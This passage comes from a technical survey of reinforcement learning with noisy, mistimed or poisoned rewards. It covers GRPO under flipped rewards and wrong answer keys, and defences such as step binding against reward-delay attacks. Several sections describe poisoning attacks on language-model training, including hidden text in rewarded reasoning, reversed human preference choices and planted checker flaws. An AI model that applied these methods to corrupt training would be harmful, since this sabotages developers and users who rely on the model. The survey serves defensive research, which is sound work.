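$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $s$ is the standard deviation of its rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. When rewards can take only two values, as *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out, the advantage of a correct answer depends only on how many answers in the group are right and wrong:

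$$A^+ = \sqrt{\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{right}}}, \qquad A^- = -\sqrt{\frac{\text{right}}{\text{wrong}}}$$

With two right answers out of eight, each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight answers receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, which *Hail to the Thief* (2025) cites in explaining why GRPO is open to attack. GRPO therefore resembles the whole-episode method, which doesn't need a reward to arrive at the right step. The timing of rewards could matter again if a developer rewards each step of the model's reasoning separately.

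### Rewards for the wrong answers

The counterpart of reshuffling is to give an answer the reward that another answer earned. Suppose the checker scores the eight answers correctly, but someone shuffles the scores at random before the learner receives them. Every answer, right or wrong, now has a 2 in 8 chance of getting a 1, so its expected advantage is

$$\tfrac{2}{8}(1.73) + \tfrac{6}{8}(-0.58) = 0$$

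On average, the update no longer favours right answers, but each update is as large as before because two answers in each group still get +1.73. Of the 28 possible pairs, only 1 contains two right answers, while 15 contain two wrong ones. The model's weights therefore move at random, and these movements cancel out only over many groups.

The table lists other ways to misplace the same two rewards and gives the average advantage of right and wrong answers under each, calculated for this example.

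| What happens to the scores | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered correctly | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Shuffled at random | 0 | 0 |
| Each moved to the next answer | −0.25 | +0.08 |
| Both 1s given to wrong answers | −0.58 | +0.19 |

The closest match to a fixed delay is to move every score to the next answer in the list, and the last score to the first answer. This does more harm than a random shuffle because no answer keeps its own score. With two right answers, each can receive a 1 only from the other, while a wrong answer can receive a 1 from either. If the answers come in random order, training therefore slightly favours wrong answers, though the bias shrinks as the group gets larger.

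In all four cases the group has two 1s and six 0s, so someone who monitored only the average reward and its spread would see no difference.

### The critical noise level

Random errors in a checker can be severe before they stop GRPO from learning. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived the critical level in a framework they call RLVεR, for reinforcement learning with verifiable noisy rewards. They treat a whole answer as one decision, either right or wrong, and describe the checker by

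$$J = P(\text{reward } 1 \mid \text{right}) - P(\text{reward } 1 \mid \text{wrong})$$

A perfect checker has $J = 1$, and a checker that ignores the answer has $J = 0$. Let $p$ be the probability that the model answers wrongly, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ the standard deviation of the rewards it receives. In the simplest case, with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer, $p$ changes at the rate

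$$\dot p = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Wrong answers die out during training if $J$ is positive and take over if it is negative, while at zero there is no systematic change. $J$ is zero when the checker's error rates in the two directions add up to 100%, which means it flips half of all rewards if the two rates are equal. In the example with eight answers, a random shuffle gives $J = 0$, moving each score along gives $-1/7$, and giving both 1s to wrong answers gives $-1/3$.

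Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 10,239 Python programming problems. They flipped rewards at random and ran each setting five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems on the first attempt.

| $J$ | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
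| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

At $J = 0$ the model kept roughly the skill it started with, and at $J = -0.1$ it lost nearly all of that skill. Part of the loss may have come from answers that exceeded the length limit, which score 0 even when they are on the right track. An attacker could therefore stop at $J = 0$ to prevent learning, but would have to go below it to destroy an existing skill. The Atari agents that could already play were more fragile, since they lost their skill even when the delays were random.

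The two settings with $J = 0.3$ differ because of $\sigma(p)$. When only 13% of answers are right, accepting 70% of the wrong ones gives many wrong answers in each group a reward of 1. Rejecting 70% of the right ones leaves few 1s, but all of them go to right answers. According to the formula, learning is initially more than twice as fast in the second case.

The paper's title refers to a further prediction that noise below the critical level changes the rate of learning but not its fate, so any $J$ above zero should eventually lead to the same accuracy. The experiments don't establish this, because training stopped after 1,410 updates, while the noisier runs were still behind. Even in theory, the prediction doesn't hold if developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, as many do. Training then settles at a lower accuracy when $J$ is lower.

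Gupta and Joshi describe another experiment that fits the theory well. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems, with rewards flipped on 40% of the training questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. With 50% flipped, it did not learn. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% flipped, where $J$ is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

### Errors in the answer key

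An error in the answer key rewards one particular wrong answer and rejects every right answer each time the question comes up, unlike a random flip. The harm depends on whether the model ever gives that wrong answer. If it never does, all the answers in the group receive 0 and the question has no effect on training.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call the harmless kind of label inactive and the other kind active. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 maths problems, using as labels either text the model was unlikely to produce (inactive) or wrong answers it had just given (active). The model averaged 24.8 on six maths tests before training, and these are its average scores afterwards.

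| Share of wrong labels | Inactive | Active |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

Inactive labels mostly waste practice. Active labels did more damage at every level, and at 90% they left the model worse than it began.

### Two studies that disagree

Two other 2026 studies used active labels but reached opposite conclusions. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced a random share of the labels with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. They compared seven model-subject pairings, usually with 2,048 training problems. With up to 30% wrong labels, most pairings scored about as well as with clean labels. Qwen models still improved at maths and science with 70% wrong labels. Llama models got worse in those subjects when 50% or more of the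 labels were wrong, as did a Qwen model on graph puzzles.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked labels taken from Qwen2.5-Math-7B's wrong answers. They used GPT-5 Pro to list every valid solution to each problem, then used a maths checker, a second language model and manual sampling to find labels that were actually correct. They removed these labels, which made up 16.4% of the total. Most had been marked wrong because the original key had missed a valid answer or the checker had not recognized an equivalent one. The remaining 12,769 problems all had wrong labels.

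A model trained on them scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on clean data, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on two other sets of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded for any answer in the right format. Averaged over the tests, the gap from clean training grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels to 9.8 points with 100%.

Zhu and Kang also tried five newer algorithms with 50% wrong labels. Some correct known biases in GRPO, some discard groups in which every answer scored the same, and some change the limits on each update. None consistently beat plain GRPO, and all ended 3.1 to 7.3 points below what plain GRPO reached with clean labels. One, PGFC, adjusts for the error rate, much as Wang, Liu and Li's correction does for flipped rewards in control tasks. It failed even when given the true rate, probably because it assumes that errors don't depend on the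 question.

Gupta and Joshi reconcile the optimistic and pessimistic findings in this field by saying that the former come from random flips and the latter from the model's own errors. That works for the experiment with 40% flips, but not for Rahman and colleagues, who used the model's own errors too. Several other differences probably matter more:

- *The comparison.* Zhu and Kang measured the loss against clean training. When Rahman and colleagues say that a model tolerates 70%, they mean that it still improves on its starting score. A model can do that and end well below what clean labels would have given it. At low noise the results hardly conflict, since a loss of 1.5 points could pass for "close".
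- *The labels.* If 16.4% of Rahman and colleagues' wrong labels were also right, a nominal 70% would really be 59%.
- *The problems.* Rahman and colleagues kept only problems that the model solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts, so each clean label had something to teach. At 70% noise, about 600 clean labels remained. In another of their experiments, eight examples were enough to raise a small Qwen model's MATH-500 score by about 30 points.
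- *The models and scoring.* Most of Rahman and colleagues' models were smaller, and their scores are averages over 16 randomly sampled answers. Zhu and Kang scored the single answer the model produces when it always picks the likeliest token.

No experiment has varied these one at a time. The first seems the most important, because it resolves much of the conflict even if both sets of results are correct.

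The critical level also has no fixed value for wrong labels. On a mislabelled question, $J$ is $-f$, where $f$ is the share of the model's wrong answers that match the label. If a share $w$ of the questions are mislabelled and lessons carry over freely between questions, the average $J$ reaches zero at

$$w = \frac{1}{1+f}$$

The critical share of wrong labels is 50% if every wrong answer matches the label and 71% if 40% of them do. The calculation is rough, but it shows how the same share of wrong labels could be above the critical level for one model and below it for another.

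Random labels did the most damage in Zhu and Kang's study, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting scores. This is surprising, because a random number between 1 and 1,000 should usually be an inactive label. The way GRPO scales rewards may explain the damage. If a single answer in a group of 16 matches by luck, its advantage is $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9, and with no correct labels in the data, nothing outweighs these rare, large updates towards guessing.

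Real mistakes in answer keys also do harm. Zhu and Kang found and corrected errors in 372 of 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries. Five models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones.

### Random rewards that raise scores

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, even though a random reward has $J = 0$ and should teach a model nothing. In the revised version of the paper, true rewards add 29.1 points. The first version also reports gains of 13.8 points from rewarding format alone and 24.1 from wrong labels, which Zhu and Kang later cleaned. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse, and that even the Qwen gains largely vanished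 on a newer test, AIME 2025.

Some of the gain may reflect a low starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that papers of this kind understate how well the models do before training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the original team, supports this argument with the finding that adding a meaningless prompt raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% without any training.

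Another explanation is that the model's training data already contained the test problems, and reinforcement learning helps it retrieve the answers it memorized. Gupta and Joshi report that when given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that random rewards sharply raised Qwen's scores on MATH-500 but produced no meaningful improvement on newly generated ten-step arithmetic. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found that incorrect rewards raised the scores of Qwen3-8B but not those of a Llama or an OLMo model.

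Shao and colleagues proposed a different mechanism, based on clipping. GRPO limits how far one update can change a token's probability, typically to 20% either way. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the limits are 0.68 and 1.02. Since no probability can exceed 1, only the lower limit can apply. Random increases and decreases therefore no longer cancel out, and the model does more of what it already tends to do. Qwen tends to write out code as part of its reasoning, which is associated with better maths scores. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, by Nathan Lambert, a co-author of the study, reports that about 65% of answers contained such code before training and over 90% did afterwards.

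*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes that clipping causes the gains from random rewards. Gupta and Joshi summarize the objections that the clipping bias is too small to provide a useful signal and that some models other than Qwen also improve. The rival explanation is that a stronger model gives fewer wrong answers that random rewards could reinforce.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested that account in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, using two snapshots of OLMo-2, an open model, taken at different points in its early training. They trained both snapshots on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, 16 times each. On answers written by the later snapshot, the later snapshot gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. On answers written by the earlier snapshot, the later one gained 4.5 and the earlier one 0.6. The number of wrong answers rewarded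 by chance was the same for both snapshots, so it can't explain the difference between them. The problems were synthetic, so memorized tests can't explain all of the gains either.

A single run from the same experiment can be misleading. The later snapshot's best run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the average gain across that set of runs was only 4.5 points. Random rewards push each run in a different direction, and someone who keeps the best run has used the test answers to choose it. Still, an average gain of 13.7 points is more than the theory allows. That gain probably depends on skills the starting model had but rarely used, which an Atari agent that starts with random play doesn't have.

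Random rewards are an unreliable way for an attacker to harm a language model. They contain no information about which answers are right, but training on them can leave the model's score unchanged or even raise it.

### Deliberate corruption

The errors in all of these experiments were random or followed the model's own mistakes, but an attacker can choose errors that do more harm. In an experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, a checker for arithmetic problems also accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model learned to exploit this, and its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the checker accepted the word only half the time, the model did not exploit it. The researchers planted the flaw to study faulty checkers, but someone who controlled the checker could do the same to ruin a model. The attack would be untargeted if the attacker didn't care which word the model repeated.

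In most published attacks on language-model training, the attacker wants a specific result. *Hail to the Thief* studies GRPO training spread over many computers, some of them controlled by an attacker. The attacker submits correct answers with unwanted text hidden in the reasoning. The checker accurately rewards the answers, but GRPO applies the same advantage to every token in a response, so the models on the other computers learn the unwanted text too.

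Other attacks corrupt human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two answers, and developers train the model on those choices, often through a reward model that predicts them. *RLHFPoison* (2023) describes a targeted attack in which a human rater reverses selected choices to make the model write longer answers. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes GRPO as essentially immune to such attacks when fixed rules provide the rewards, because there are no human preferences to corrupt. An attacker could still tamper with the answer key or with the rewards as they pass from the checker to the learner.

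Searches found no plainly untargeted attack on preference data, though one may exist. The closest is what *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) calls alignment deterioration, an attack that makes a model less helpful or more toxic. It is still targeted, because it damages one chosen quality and does so only when a trigger appears in the prompt.

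Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, give a result that an untargeted attacker could adapt. They study direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the choices without a separate reward model, and they assume a simple class of policies. Reversing one choice then shifts the training gradient by a fixed amount, whatever the model has learned so far. To install a target policy exactly, the attacker must reverse at least

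$$\frac{\|g^\dagger\|}{2\beta}$$

choices, where $g^\dagger$ is the gradient of the clean training objective at the target policy and $\beta$ is a setting of DPO. An attacker who would accept any bad policy could look for one with a small $g^\dagger$, although the formula gives only a minimum and the attack might need many more reversals.

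## How to protect the timing of rewards

Developers can protect the reward channel, so that each reward reaches the right record, or use a learner that depends less on exact timing. Only one defence appears to have been tested directly against a reward delay attack, the order check that Sarkar and colleagues tried themselves. Agents using it still scored near the minimum in Pong. The other protections come from research on accidental delays and false reward values, or follow from how the attack works, so their strength against deliberate delays is untested.

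### Checking the order and matching the step

Sarkar and colleagues describe secure time stamps as a minimal protection that is easy to add. Their learner uses the stamps only to check that each reward is newer than the one before. But if a stamp identifies the step that earned the reward, the learner can also store the reward in that step's record, however late it arrives, which is called step binding here.

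Suppose again that an agent wins a point at step 3 and loses one at step 6, and the attacker delivers every reward two steps late.

| Arrives at step | Reward | Stamp | Record used with an order check | Record used with step binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | +1 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 7 | 0 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| 8 | −1 | 6 | 8 | 6 |

The stamps always increase, so the order check passes, and the learner credits the win to step 5. With step binding, the learner credits it to step 3, and the delay does no harm.

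A stricter order check could require consecutive stamps, which would reveal dropped rewards but not a fixed delay.

| Protection | Rewards out of order | Dropped rewards | Fixed delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stamps must increase | Detected | Missed | Missed |
| Stamps must be consecutive | Detected | Detected | Missed |
| Step binding | Harmless | Detected | Harmless |

The learner could also reject every reward whose stamp differs from the current step. However, an attacker could then make the learner discard any reward by delaying it by one step.

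Step binding adds very little overhead to a DQN. The learner stores the state, action and next state immediately and fills in the reward when it arrives. With a maximum delay of eight steps, about eight records are incomplete at any time in a buffer that may hold a million. A policy gradient learner that collects 2,000 steps before each update would wait at most eight more steps.

### Where the stamp comes from

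The stamp has to identify the data used to calculate the reward, not when the calculation finished. In the lane-keeping car, a delayed task might calculate the reward for step 100 at step 105. If the task stamps the reward with the current time, step binding puts it in the wrong record. The camera image should therefore carry a step number, which the task copies onto the reward. If the state comes from the same image, the learner can match the reward to the state by step number without relying on clocks, which an attacker might disturb.

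A cryptographic signature can stop an attacker from changing the number, but the attacker in Sarkar and colleagues' threat model can read memory and might find the key there.

Another option is to calculate the state and reward in a single task, so that the scheduler can delay them together but not separate them. The agent then has to wait for both before it acts, which could be dangerous in a car. Storing the images and calculating the rewards later is safer, because the agent needs rewards to learn, but not to choose its next action.

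A developer can also use stored images to audit the rewards. In the earlier example of a lost game of Pong, an eight-step delay changed the rewards of 42 out of 1,000 steps. A developer who recalculated the rewards for 100 randomly chosen steps would find at least one error about 99% of the time. The audit fails if the attacker can alter the stored images or the program that checks them.

Sarkar and colleagues expect that ensuring synchrony will often require hardware support, but they neither describe nor test a design. A camera with a built-in counter and signing key could produce numbers that a compromised scheduler cannot forge, but the scheduler could still skip the reward task. Guaranteed delivery would also require processor time the attacker cannot take away, or a separate processor.

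### Missing rewards and waiting

Step binding still lets the attacker drop rewards, so the learner has to decide how to handle the missing ones. Replacing them with zeros is risky. If going left earns 2 and going right earns 1, an attacker who drops every reward for going left makes it appear to earn 0, which is worse than going right.

Discarding incomplete records prevents this but can introduce another bias. Suppose an action earns +1 in 60% of attempts and −1 in the rest, for an average of 0.2. If the attacker drops two thirds of the +1 rewards, every 100 attempts leave 20 wins and 40 losses, and the average becomes −0.33. If many rewards are missing, the safest response is to stop training. The agent then learns nothing more, but the attacker cannot ruin the skill it already has.

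The learner also needs a deadline after which it treats a late reward as missing. In *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays*, the agent can use an observation only after it has received and used all earlier ones. If a learner applied this rule to rewards, an attacker could halt learning by dropping a single reward. Step binding avoids this problem because the learner can use each record as soon as its reward arrives.

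Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour (2020), in *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback*, calculated how much late feedback costs when the learner knows where it belongs. In their model, the feedback for a whole episode arrives some number of episodes late, and an adversary fixes all the delays before training starts. Let $K$ be the number of episodes and $D$ the sum of their delays. If the feedback eventually reveals the cost of every action, including those the agent did not take, regret grows roughly as

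$$\sqrt{K+D}$$

If every episode's feedback arrives eight episodes late, $D = 8K$ and regret is about three times what it would be without delay. A delay of eight steps is far shorter than a delay of eight episodes.

A simpler method runs several copies of an ordinary learner and gives them the episodes in turn, so that each copy gets its feedback before it plays again. Over $K$ episodes, its regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{K(d_{\max}+1)}$, where $d_{\max}$ is the longest delay, so missing feedback from a single episode can make the bound useless. Over 10,000 episodes, ignoring constants, the bound is 100 without delays. If one episode's feedback never arrives, $d_{\max}$ can be close to 10,000 and the bound rises to about 10,000, while the $\sqrt{K+D}$ bound rises only to about 141. Lancewicki and colleagues' algorithm updates whenever feedback arrives and ignores feedback that is extremely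 late.

The guarantee is weaker when the learner sees only the costs of its own actions, as an Atari agent does. For that case, Lancewicki and colleagues prove a bound of about $(K+D)^{2/3}$. *Near-Optimal Regret for Adversarial MDP with Delayed Bandit Feedback* (2022) improves it to $\sqrt{K+D}$ with an inefficient algorithm that treats every possible policy as a separate option.

### Learning how late the rewards are

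If rewards carry no timestamps, the learner can try to infer the delay. *Multiple Model Q-Learning for Stochastic Asynchronous Rewards* (Campbell, Givigi and Schwartz, 2016) presents a version of Q-learning for rewards that arrive at random times. Campbell's thesis on this line of work, *Multiple Model Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Poissonian Time Delays*, combines Q-learning with hypothesis testing so that the learner estimates the delay while it learns the task.

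The method allows rewards to arrive out of order or several at once. *To overhear or not to overhear* (2018), a paper on wireless networks, describes an extension of this kind that learns a value for each combination of state, action and delay.

Campbell compared the algorithm with ordinary Q-learning in a grid world, a robot simulator and an experiment with a small wheeled robot. The algorithm did better in all three when delays varied. According to the abstract of the original conference paper, in the IEEE Systems, Man, and Cybernetics Society's *2014 Best oral presentation and paper*, no one had previously considered rewards that arrive out of order or overlap.

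The method assumes that delays follow a Poisson distribution. With an average delay of two steps, about 14% of rewards arrive on time, 27% arrive exactly two steps late and 5% arrive at least five steps late. It is therefore hard to tell which step earned any single reward, but the pattern of delays becomes clear over many rewards.

An attacker could delay rewards by an average of two steps until the learner settles on that estimate, then switch to six. A delay that depends on the agent's actions is worse, because a single average cannot describe it. Campbell's tests used random delays, so they do not show how well the method would work against either attack.

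### Memory does not stop a chosen delay

Adding recent history to the agent's state can make up for a constant delay, but not always for a long one. *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies* found that in Atari experiments where actions took effect 25 steps late, an agent with an enlarged state did no better than one that ignored the delay.

Memory can also fail against short delays if the attacker chooses them. In the earlier example of an attacker who watches the actions, each reward (+1 for left, −1 for right) reaches the agent at its next choice, and only if it switches direction. If the agent remembers its previous choice, it sees a consistent set of rewards:

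| Previous choice | Present choice | Reward received |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 0 |
| Left | Right | +1 |
| Right | Left | −1 |
| Right | Right | 0 |

The best plan under these rewards is to switch to the right once, collect +1 and never go left again, but the agent would really earn −1 every time. A longer memory would not help, because the received reward depends only on these two choices.

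Step binding defeats this attack. It assigns the +1 to the left turn that produced it and the −1 to the right turn. Suppose the agent goes left with probability $p$ each time and counts missing rewards as 0. The average reward is $1-p$ for going left and $-p$ for going right, so going left averages 1 more.

### Spreading the return over the steps

RUDDER, a method by Arjona-Medina and colleagues, relies on an episode's total reward, which stays the same when rewards are delayed within the episode. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) explains that RUDDER trains a neural network with memory to predict an episode's return, then divides the prediction into contributions from individual steps.

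Suppose the network's predicted return for a rally in Pong rises from 0 to 0.8 when the agent plays a decisive stroke, then to 1 when the ball passes the opponent. RUDDER can give the stroke a reward of 0.8 and the later step 0.2. The learner trains on these new rewards, so the stroke gets credit immediately.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested RUDDER on an artificial task with delayed rewards. The table gives the average number of episodes, over 100 trials, that each method needed to learn the task. The Monte Carlo method learns from whole returns.

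| Delay | RUDDER | Monte Carlo | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,520 | 10,921 | 66,141 |
| 20 | 3,814 | 22,911 | 171,572 |
| 35 | 3,850 | 50,464 | 383,422 |

RUDDER's learning time barely changed as the delay grew, while Q-learning's rose almost sixfold. The delays in this test came from the task, not an attacker. RUDDER learned slowly on the robots in Han and colleagues' comparison, so its advantage does not hold everywhere.

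In principle, RUDDER should work even when an attacker chooses the delays, provided every reward arrives before the episode ends, because the total is still correct. The network must learn which steps predict that total, which is difficult in a long game of Pong with dozens of points. Dropped rewards defeat the method more directly because they change the total. An attacker who drops rewards only after certain actions could cause the network to assign credit wrongly.

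*Episodic Return Decomposition* describes two later methods for dividing an episode's return among its steps. One fits a reward for each step so that the rewards add up to the return, and the other gives every step an equal share. Equal division doesn't depend on when rewards arrive, but the learner needs many episodes to find out which actions usually appear in episodes with high returns.

### The price of facing a chosen delay

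Researchers have worked out the difference between fixed and chosen delays most precisely for bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly picks an action and there are no changing states. *Nonstochastic Bandits with Composite Anonymous Feedback* (2021) studies a bandit problem in which the loss from one action can arrive in parts over several rounds. The learner sees only the total loss that arrives in each round, not which actions caused it, and the losses do not depend on its earlier choices.

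In *Bounded Memory Adversarial Bandits with Composite Anonymous Delayed Feedback*, Wan, Sun and Zhang (2022) let an adversary choose both losses and delays after seeing the learner's past actions. In their two-action example, the good action has a loss of 0 and the bad one a loss of 1 in every odd round, but the adversary delays this loss by one round. In each even round, both actions have a loss of 1 if the learner chose the good action in the round before, and 0 otherwise.

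| Choice in the odd round | Delayed loss | Loss in the next round | Losses the learner sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good action | 0 | 1 | 0, then 1 |
| Bad action | 1 | 0 | 0, then 1 |

The learner sees the same losses whatever it does, so it cannot tell which action is better in the odd rounds. This adversary is more powerful than a reward delay attacker because it also controls the losses. If it controls only the delays, Wan and colleagues prove that learning is possible but slower. Regret over $T$ rounds must grow roughly as $T^{2/3}$ in the worst case, compared with $\sqrt{T}$ when the delays are also fixed in advance. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, that is a regret of 10,000 instead of 1,000.

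Their remedy, like Mondal and Aggarwal's, is to change actions rarely. The learner repeats one action for a batch of rounds and uses the average loss, so losses that cross into or out of the batch have little effect on the average. The method works only if every loss arrives, so it doesn't protect against dropped losses.

A similar approach for Pong would keep one policy for many games and judge it by its total score. An eight-step delay would then affect only the last few steps of that batch of games. But the agent would have to play many games to evaluate each policy.

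### Defences against false values

Wu and colleagues' survey groups attacks by whether they disturb states, actions, rewards or the model, with no separate group for timing. Defences against false values often rely on detecting unusual numbers or signs of the attacker's goal, so they may miss a reward that is merely late.

The defence in *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* first limits each reward to the range from −2 to 2. It then discards any record whose reward is more than a set number of standard deviations (two by default) from the average of recently accepted rewards. The initial average comes from ten rewards collected before the attack begins. In a simulated wireless network, with ten random seeds, the defence kept performance higher when an attacker flipped the signs of rewards. The paper suggests that the filter would also work against other attacks, but it tests the defence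 only against sign flipping.

The filter would not help against delays in Pong, since every late reward has a normal value. Without an attack, it could still stop the agent from learning. The first ten rewards in Pong are almost always 0, so their standard deviation is 0 and the filter would reject every point from then on. A longer initial period would not solve the problem, because in the example of a game lost 21–0 over 1,000 steps, each lost point is almost seven standard deviations from the average. The filter suits tasks with frequent rewards of similar size.

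In *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021) base their defense on the assumption that the attacker changes the rewards as little as possible to make one target policy beat every alternative by a margin $\epsilon$. The attacker may therefore have made an alternative look worse if it trails the target by exactly $\epsilon$, but had no reason to change one that trails by more.

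For example, suppose a task has one state, $\epsilon = 0.1$, and the agent sees rewards of 0.5 for the target action, 0.4 for two others and 0.1 for a fourth. The two actions at 0.4 are suspicious because they are exactly $\epsilon$ below the target. By Banihashem and colleagues' result, the attacker added to the target whatever it took from these two, so the three true rewards still add up to 1.3. An agent that picks each of the three a third of the time is certain to average at least 0.43, while the target alone could be worth much less.

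In a task with four states, the best policy had a true score of 0.34, the attacker's target policy scored −0.42, and the defence's policy scored 0.03. The defence therefore recovered more than half of the loss. This defence does not carry over to untargeted delays, because there the attacker has no target policy to promote by a set margin and does not try to minimize changes in value.

### Guessing the attack

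*Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning* (Nika, Singla and Radanovic, 2023) extends this defence to an attacker who changes $\epsilon$ from round to round. The defender tries different guesses for $\epsilon$ and learns which ones lead to good policies. To do this, the defender must know how the attacker calculates false rewards and see the true score of the chosen policy after every round.

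A navigation task with nine states and two actions has 512 possible policies, but the defender had only 20 guesses to compare. This defender learned much faster than one who ignored the false rewards and tried the policies themselves. Nika and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, a defender who does not know the attack method falls further and further behind one who does. Their experiments used three small artificial environments.

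The same idea could work against a fixed delay. A defender could train 17 copies of an agent, shift the rewards earlier by a different number of steps for each copy, from 0 to 16, and keep the copy that scores best. The defender would need a trustworthy score for each game. The total reward could serve, because an attacker who can delay rewards but not drop them leaves it almost unchanged. This defence would take up to 17 times as much training. Random delays would defeat it because no single shift puts every reward in the right record. An attacker who watches the agent's actions could exploit the same weakness.

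Banihashem and colleagues also discuss learners that tolerate arbitrary corruption in a limited number of episodes. This includes wrong timing, so the learners' guarantees could in principle cover a brief delay attack. But an attacker who controls the scheduler can delay rewards in every episode and would soon exceed the limit.

Defenses that train an agent to expect interference may be easier to adapt to mistimed rewards. *Can In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) develops a training method meant to help agents that learn in context withstand corrupted rewards. A developer could prepare such an agent by delaying, reordering and dropping rewards in simulated tasks. The training would need a secure reward channel, and the agent might still fail against a kind of delay it had not met in training.
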